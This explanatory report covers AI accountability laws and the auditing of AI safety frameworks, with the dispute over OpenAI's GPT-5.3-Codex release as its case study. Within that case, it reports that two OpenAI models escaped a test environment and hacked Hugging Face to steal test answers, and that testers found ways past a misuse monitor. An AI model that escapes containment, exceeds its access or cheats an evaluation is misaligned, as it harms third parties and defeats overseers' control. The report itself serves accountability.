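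The attorney general enforces the Colorado law and, until 2030, must allow 60 days to fix any curable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads the cure period as applying only to civil penalties, which would let the attorney general seek a court order to stop the practice without waiting.

A defence can also depend on publication alone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect the developer of a highly capable model from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill is separate from the Illinois law on safety frameworks. Such a defence would give every developer good reason to publish a protocol whether or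 not it followed one, so readers could infer almost nothing about a developer's conduct from publication.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The European Union gives some standards a stronger legal effect. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". European standards bodies then write detailed standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard for the Act. Authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

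The presumption spares a company from having to explain why its testing satisfies the Act. An authority that disagrees must instead show that the system does not conform to the standard, or that it fails the law despite conforming. But the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping gives no presumption about accuracy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself create the presumption, however rigorous the audit.

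The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Tarnbrook's model would fall under these rules if the company lent in the EU. The provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so a reader who sees the resulting declaration should still ask for the test results. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the requirements for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late.

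The Commission is using a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, until harmonised standards are available. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The duties it addresses began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

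Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they must meet the underlying AI Act obligations either way. A developer that signs may rely on the code to show compliance, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must satisfy the Commission some other way. Breaching the obligations can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code creates no presumption of conformity, and it states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing therefore shows how a developer plans to meet its obligations, but the developer needs records of what it did for each model to show that it has met them.

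### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

Three American states have laws that make a developer's self-written safety framework enforceable. They are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The laws are so similar that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes them as an emerging de facto national standard.

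The main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount only the largest training runs reach. The laws do not cover a bank or lender that builds a product on someone else's model, so Tarnbrook has no duties under any of them.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.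 The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models.

California's legislature chose ten topics that developers must address in their disclosures but let developers decide how to address them. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more, a description "in detail". One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer that responds by committing to particular parts of NIST's framework may make those parts binding on itself, although NIST designed them to be optional.

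| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the same law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

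The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must register with the state and whistleblower protections begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework duty starts a year later. The Act's enrolled text gives no separate date for the ban on false statements, so that ban seems to apply from 2027. A developer that tells Illinois customers in 2027 that it complies with the state's framework requirement would be claiming to meet a duty that has not yet begun.

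Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Those below the revenue threshold only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. All three states let a developer put this information in a model card or system card. The same card can therefore contain both voluntary and legally required statements, and an auditor should work out which are which.

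#### What counts as a violation

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before release. None of the three states required that promise, but once the developer has made it, releasing a single model without the tests violates its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. If the developer had promised only to "consult outside experts where appropriate", the same release would probably be lawful.

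The developer may also change its framework, and the laws don't forbid changes that weaken it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone checking a claim of compliance therefore needs the version in force when the developer made the relevant decision, which may differ from the one now on its website.

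All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Although the ban applies to smaller frontier developers, the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, might still apply.

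A statement does not break the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a chief executive might announce that the company has finished all the tests its framework requires, relying on a report from the testing team that turns out to be wrong. If it was reasonable to rely on the report, the announcement is not a violation. The missed tests are still a violation, because the exception covers statements and not failures to follow the framework. An honest and lawful claim of compliance can therefore be false.

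Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An explained redaction lets readers see where evidence is missing, unlike an ordinary omission. But the public cannot check whether the removed text supports the developer's claim.

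#### Who can check

In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The attorney general also brings the penalty cases in New York and Illinois, and neither state's law gives private citizens a new right to sue. Outsiders can still compare a developer's conduct with its framework and complain, as a watchdog group did over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

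Large developers must send state officials summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months. The public does not receive these summaries. New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has broad power to write rules, which California did not give its own agency. New York could use this power to define "in detail", which would turn some vague commitments into criteria that a developer can fail.

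Earlier drafts of the laws were stronger. According to California's committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, adding the good-faith exception, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York reduced its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company may well worry more about bad publicity and the risk of further violations than about the fine.

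A legal penalty for false statements can make a developer's claim that it follows its framework stronger evidence, even if the document's wording stays the same, provided developers believe that somebody will check. Suppose that without a penalty, 80% of non-compliant developers would make the claim. It would then raise a reader's confidence only from 50% to 54%, as the lenders' written policies did in the earlier example. If fear of a penalty cut that share to 40%, the claim would raise confidence from 50% to 70%. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

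President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. If a court struck these laws down or Congress preempted them, the frameworks could stay online unchanged, but the states could no longer use these laws to enforce the frameworks.

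### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a test of whether a legal duty to publish is enough to produce good evidence. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias within a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeat violations.

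The required audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group, the auditor divides its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool passes men twice as often as women meets the audit requirement by publishing that result, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. An employer that says it complies with Local Law 144 is therefore claiming that the tool was tested and the results were disclosed, not that the tool is fair.

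For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%).

The more than 95% of employers for whom no audit report was found did not necessarily all break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not apply, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. Employers make this decision themselves and need not tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish. As evidence of a violation, a missing report therefore has a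 likelihood ratio close to 1, even though the law requires every employer it covers to publish one.

The city did little to settle the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies.

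The auditors identified 17 potential violations but did not prove them. Even so, the wide gap between their findings and the department's suggests that the department's clean results were poor evidence that the companies complied. Under Local Law 144, some employers published documents that they probably would not have published otherwise, but readers had no good way to tell why other employers published nothing.

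The state laws on frontier developers avoid part of this problem. They use revenue and computing power to determine which companies are covered, and both can be measured, so a company has less room to decide quietly that it is exempt. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have registered, and a missing name will be easier to notice among a small group of well-known companies than among thousands of employers. But an attorney general's office that waits for complaints could repeat the city's experience, particularly where the evidence of a breach is in a developer's internal test records. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois may help with that.

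### How much flexibility the law should allow

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), defends California's SB 53 on the ground that AI changes too fast for anyone to know yet which rules will work. Regulators may lock in ineffective policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Frontier developers also hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and is meant to give the government a way to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

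This argument is strongest where no good test exists. If a statute had fixed a list of dangerous-capability tests in 2023, the list would probably be out of date by now, and developers might have kept running the tests because the law required it, long after they stopped being informative. NIST's refusal to set a single risk tolerance has a similar justification, since a lender and a hospital should not necessarily accept the same error rate.

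Because voluntary frameworks let each developer choose its own thresholds, people who rely on the documents cannot easily compare two claims of compliance. New York's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary. The law it then passed standardised the topics of these disclosures much more than their content.

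A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to outside testing before every release takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer commitments avoids. Customers, employees and investors may press for specific commitments, and a developer that wants to be trusted can still choose to make them. But at each yearly revision, lawyers will have a chance to weaken those commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

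Legislators could reduce this problem without telling developers how to make their models safe. They could require each framework to state its commitments specifically enough for an outsider to check whether the developer met them, including a date, the models covered and the record that would show compliance. Developers would still choose the tests and thresholds. They could still set low thresholds, but these would be visible and much harder to pass off as strict.

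The case for flexible law in *Trust but Verify* also depends on verification. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, a published framework in California is good evidence of what a developer has promised and is legally bound to do, but other records are needed to show whether the developer did it.

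## What a written policy can show

A written policy directly proves only that someone wrote it. A signature or meeting minutes can show that someone with authority approved it by a certain date. Without such a record, the document may be a draft.

An auditor can use a policy's date, approval record and text to disprove some claims. If Tarnbrook approved its policy on reviewing models in January 2025, the policy cannot have governed a model that the company released in November 2024. Managers who approved a limit on wrongful refusals cannot later claim that nobody had thought of the problem. If Tarnbrook claims in a brochure that its rules require outside testing of every model, but the policy makes such testing optional, the claim is false regardless of what staff do in practice.

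### One clause and the records behind it

Suppose the policy file contains the sentence "High-risk models are reviewed before release." Managers can easily approve this because it commits nobody in particular. It doesn't identify the reviewer or define "high-risk", "reviewed" or "release". To get evidence of Tarnbrook's conduct, an auditor would ask for different records at each stage.

| Stage | What the auditor wants to know | Records to request |
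|---|---|---|
| Design | Would the rule stop a bad model if everyone followed it? | The definition of "high-risk", the procedure for rating models, the reviewer's authority to block a release, a blank review form |
| Implementation | Did Tarnbrook set up the review? | Minutes appointing the reviewers, the settings of the release software, the full trail for one release |
| Operation | Did reviewers do their job before every release that year? | A complete list of releases, each model's risk rating, dated reviews, emergency releases, rejected models |

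A poorly designed policy can fail even if everyone follows it. If a team rates the risk of its own model, it can avoid a review by rating the model low-risk. A reviewer who reports to the head of product may find it hard to block a launch that the head of product has promised to investors.

The settings of the release software are probably the best record of whether a policy has been implemented. If the software refuses to deploy a model without the reviewer's approval, the auditor can try to deploy a dummy model and check that the software blocks it. If approval is given by email, the auditor learns only that staff are supposed to send one.

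Operation takes the most work to verify. Suppose Tarnbrook, which also has models for fraud checks and marketing, hands over nine signed reviews, one for each of the nine models it released in 2025 and classed as high-risk. The auditor starts instead from the deployment log, which lists 22 releases. Three of the 13 models classed as low-risk recommend loan refusals, which makes them high-risk under Tarnbrook's own definition, and nobody reviewed them. One of the nine signed reviews is dated two days after the release. Tarnbrook therefore reviewed 8 of 12 high-risk models in time, or 67%, although the folder appeared to show 100% and every document in it was genuine. With only 22 releases, the auditor can check them all and avoid the uncertainty that a sample would leave even if it turned up no failures.

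### Wording an auditor can test

A better clause would make much of this argument about definitions unnecessary. Tarnbrook could write:

> The risk committee reviews every new or changed model that recommends loan refusals. It records its decision and the model's version number on a review form at least five working days before the model scores a real application. It rejects any model that, on the previous calendar year's loans, recommends refusal for more than 15% of borrowers who repaid.

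This version has a named actor (the committee), a trigger (a new or changed model that recommends refusals), a threshold (15%), a deadline (five working days) and a required record (the form). The company can fail to meet each of these separately. The head of product might sign in the committee's place, or the team might retrain the model and skip the review. The committee might approve a model at 17%, or approve it the night before launch. If there is no form, the auditor doesn't have to accept someone's recollection of the meeting in its place.

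*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing rules for AI agents as "cards" that software can read. Each rule states the actor, the action, the condition and whether the agent may proceed, must stop or must ask a person. A rule can also list the evidence it requires. Exceptions need an approver, a justification and an expiry date, and each card has a version number. A program rejects cards that have missing parts or would let staff delete logs before the next scheduled review. It checks only for completeness and consistency, so it would pass a card that nobody had connected to the software it was meant to govern.

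Developers of the most capable models mix testable wording with wording that no one could breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's designated safety framework under California's SB 53.

| Commitment by OpenAI | Could an auditor find a breach? |
|---|---|
| It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | No, because OpenAI may also ask nobody |
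| It estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" | Only if OpenAI records each decision not to estimate one |
| It documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable | Yes, if the document is missing, though its quality is a matter of judgement |
| It publishes a changelog within 30 days of a material update | Yes, by comparing dates, unless the parties disagree about "material" |
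| It assesses the framework at least once every 12 months | Yes |

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Show Your Work* (2026) that auditors cannot meaningfully check a promise that a developer "may" seek expert input. A policy's wording will matter more once the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

Some of this discretion is reasonable, because outside experts may have nothing useful to add about a minor update, and requiring them every time would take effort away from riskier models. A company can make the discretion auditable by naming the person who decides whether outside testing is appropriate and requiring that person to record the reasons. The auditor can then check for missing decisions and for reasons that make no sense.

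A rule can be testable and still protect nobody, such as one requiring the chief executive to hold a five-minute safety meeting every March, which names an actor and a deadline and would leave an obvious record. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) therefore examined what OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But an internal Safety Advisory Group only advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. An auditor could confirm that everyone followed this procedure without learning whether the safeguards were good enough.

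### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 shows how much can depend on one clause. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

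A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models at the High level in cybersecurity. Internal deployment means use by the company's own staff, and a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. The safeguards column does not make this requirement conditional on autonomy. OpenAI mentions autonomy in the next column, which describes the risk that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

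The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with the law, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had already given this reading in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous.

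#### Two readings of one table

The text supports the critics. The column that lists what OpenAI must do contains no exception for models without autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. That suggests OpenAI should have made this claim in a report on its safeguards, rather than treating it as a reason not to need safeguards.

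OpenAI's reading also has some merit. The risk column gives the reason for the safeguard, and if the danger arises only when a model can also act alone for long periods, requiring the safeguard for other models achieves little. The text was also not entirely clear to outsiders before anyone had a stake in this model. In April 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, interpreted High cyber capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualified this with "probably".

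#### Proxy tests for autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and on proxies such as TerminalBench, which test something related that is easier to measure.

Other evidence in the card is mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. In other tests by Irregular, it sometimes asked for hints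 or gave up, despite instructions not to.

OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards under its own interpretation.

#### What the records could settle

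| Question | Best records | Could they settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the framework require? | The text of April 2025 | Not alone, though it favours the critics |
| Did OpenAI hold its reading before the release? | Drafts and dated records of the Safety Advisory Group | Largely |
| Did OpenAI have adequate misalignment safeguards? | The system card, internal reports, monitoring logs | Largely |
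| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Test results and expert judgements | No, without an agreed test and threshold |
| Did OpenAI break California law? | All of the above | No, a court would have to decide |

Records of OpenAI's earlier reading would be especially informative. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor could ask for what the group wrote about this model. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if records from January show members discussing autonomy and deciding that its absence made the safeguards unnecessary. If nobody mentioned the condition until the week of the release, the account would look more like a justification found afterwards.

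OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. Readers can give such a concession more weight than the favourable statements around it, because OpenAI had little to gain by making it up.

#### What happened later

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the office's silence whether it examined and rejected the complaint or never examined it.

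The dispute reopened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly acted on their own for days. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident makes OpenAI's defence much harder to use for the newer models, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. It also gives some reason to distrust proxy tests, as does OpenAI's separate disclosure, also in July, that its existing evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

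Several experts told Nolan that the hack appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical", the higher danger level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but pointed to a gap in the wording, because one route to Critical requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included every level.

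The trigger for the halt is also unclear. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as Critical. If the duty to halt begins when a model has the capability, it may have begun well before August, but if it begins with OpenAI's designation, it began on 1 September. An auditor would need to know which date counts, when OpenAI had specified its safeguards, and whether pausing one training run amounts to halting "further development". The auditor could not answer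 these questions from the framework's wording, so better record-keeping would not be enough to resolve them.

### Policies that change

OpenAI had two frameworks by the time it designated Astra as Critical. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The newer framework repeats the Critical cybersecurity threshold almost word for word as "Tier 3", but it leaves out the promise to halt development and commits OpenAI only to not deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. It also leaves out the disputed line about misalignment safeguards for internal use.

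The statement that OpenAI "follows its safety framework" could refer to either of two documents. The newer one, which OpenAI designates for California law, lacks two of the commitments that attracted the most attention in 2026. A lawyer could argue that both documents count, because OpenAI describes its practices as the two "together". An auditor who assessed OpenAI against only the newer framework might report full conformity without examining either of the disputed commitments.

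Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer, so it loses most of its value to outsiders if the developer can withdraw it as competition grows.

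An auditor has to judge each decision against the version of the policy in force at the time. Suppose a developer begins training a model in January under a policy that requires a pause if safeguards fall short. It drops that requirement in February, finds in March that its safeguards do fall short, and continues training. The March decision conforms to the new policy but would have breached the old one. "We complied with our policy throughout the year" would be true, but readers who remembered the January version would probably misunderstand it. The auditor should give the policy version and date for each decision, and describe any change that weakened a rule.

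The order of events also matters. If the same developer had received the bad test results in January, before it weakened the policy, the auditor should report this, even if the developer followed every procedure for changing the policy. The dates on the test report and the board's approval would show the order.

Clarifications are harder to classify because they may either interpret the existing rule or change it. OpenAI said its February note explained what the framework had always meant, and promised to make this explicit in a later version. If that is right, an auditor still checks compliance against the old text and can use the note to interpret it. If the note added a new condition, OpenAI amended the framework in a system card on the day it first needed the change. Earlier cases could have shown how staff applied the rule, but there were none because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model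 at that level. A company can avoid this problem by applying a new reading only to later decisions, or by having someone outside the release team approve it first.

Organisations change too, sometimes without changing their policies. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI disputed this, saying that the team remained. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. A policy can keep assigning work to a team that no longer has the staff to do it, so an auditor can check the person or team a rule names against organisation charts, job descriptions and recent decisions.

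### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies' public disclosures against eight voluntary commitments made from 2023 onward. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

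A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. It doesn't show that the weights were unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, though they could have an outsider confirm that it exists. The scores are therefore best read as measures of how much each company had shown. A high total is also weak evidence that a company kept any particular promise. Half a year after OpenAI received the highest score, it was in a dispute over whether it had followed one line of its own framework.

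*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found in the frameworks would have scored 52%.

A score for a written framework measures its design, so a company could score well with an excellent framework it ignores, or badly with a modest one it follows fully. Because small promises are easier to keep, design scores and compliance scores need to be read together. A reader who knows only that a developer kept 95% of its commitments should also find out what they were.

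### Do written policies change conduct?

Sociologists have long suspected that organizations adopt many policies mainly for show. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The law banned discrimination without specifying how employers should comply, so they created anti-discrimination policies and special offices. These signalled attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted.

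*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more likely over time to treat the mere presence of such structures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. If regulators treat AI policies the same way, companies will have good reason to invest in writing them and much less reason to invest in following them.

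Michael Power describes a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Many activities are hard to inspect directly, so auditors inspect the organisation's system for controlling them, which leaves records. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors can check. At Tarnbrook, underwriters might spend more time completing review forms and less time reading applications, and the audit results would improve.

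Some written arrangements seem to change outcomes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared the make-up of management before and after employers adopted various diversity measures. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had little effect. Measures that made particular people responsible, such as a dedicated committee or staff position, led to the broadest gains for white women, Black women and Black men. The measures were not randomly assigned, so greater commitment among the employers that adopted them may explain part of the difference. Still, the result supports the advice to name who is responsible.

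Medicine offers a more direct comparison, because hospitals in different places adopted much the same document. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist for surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) compares results at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes small enough to be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

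Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a control group, and Ontario's hospitals started with much lower death rates, so they had less room to improve. The results probably also differed because the eight hospitals had volunteered and received help introducing the checklist, while some Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. An auditor who had seen only the checklist and the reported rate of use could not have told which group would save more lives.

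The evidence from AI developers is more limited, and OpenAI's record fits both views. According to the system card, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High led OpenAI to add a system to monitor users' requests for dangerous cyber help and to have testers spend 3,526 hours attacking part of it. The testers found six ways to get past it consistently. In August the company accepted a costly delay to its largest training run. Yet it released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that a plain reading of the same framework seemed to require. OpenAI might also have taken some of these precautions without a written policy, particularly after its models had hacked another company.

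An auditor can look for decisions that took more time or work because of a policy. At Tarnbrook, the auditor would ask for every model the risk committee rejected, delayed or sent back, and compare the version the team submitted with the one it released. If the committee rejected nothing in a year, the team may build good models, or the committee may approve everything. To help tell which, the auditor could have an independent reviewer reassess a few of the approved models without seeing the committee's decision.

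## What model documentation can show

According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to document a trained model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations. Researchers have also proposed datasheets for training data, FactSheets for AI services, and system cards for large models and their effects on society. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares these formats and describes model cards as widely recognised but static in practice. It describes system cards as better at showing risks to society, but says they take a lot of resources to maintain.

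Developers on Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models, upload a model card as a text file alongside the model. Large developers often publish a system card with a major release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of a card's contents may be required by law, since California, New York and Illinois let developers put their transparency reports in a card.

### What a card proves and what it only asserts

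Suppose the bank that funds Tarnbrook's loans receives the card for version 3 of the loan model, dated 2 March 2026. If the date is genuine, the card proves some things without further checking.

| Statement on the card | What the card proves | What needs other records |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 3.0, released 2 March 2026" | Which model the card is about | Whether that version is scoring applications today |
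| "For personal loans only" | Tarnbrook told readers not to use it for anything else | Whether staff use it for business loans |
| "Less dependable for people with under a year of credit history" | Tarnbrook knew of this weakness by 2 March | How large the weakness is, and whether anyone acted on it |
| "Trained on loans from 2019 to 2023" | Only that Tarnbrook says so | The training files and logs |
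| "Recommends refusing 12% of borrowers who repaid" | Only that Tarnbrook says so | The test data, and ideally a second run of the test |

A published statement of intended use or of a known weakness establishes what the developer has declared or acknowledged. A published test score does not establish how the model performs, because Tarnbrook could publish a wrong score as easily as a right one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what models achieved in independent use.

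Disclosed weaknesses are often the most useful part of a model card, if they are specific. A developer could write "The model may make mistakes" without running any tests, because it is true of every model. The warning about short credit histories suggests that someone at Tarnbrook compared results for different groups of borrowers and noticed a problem.

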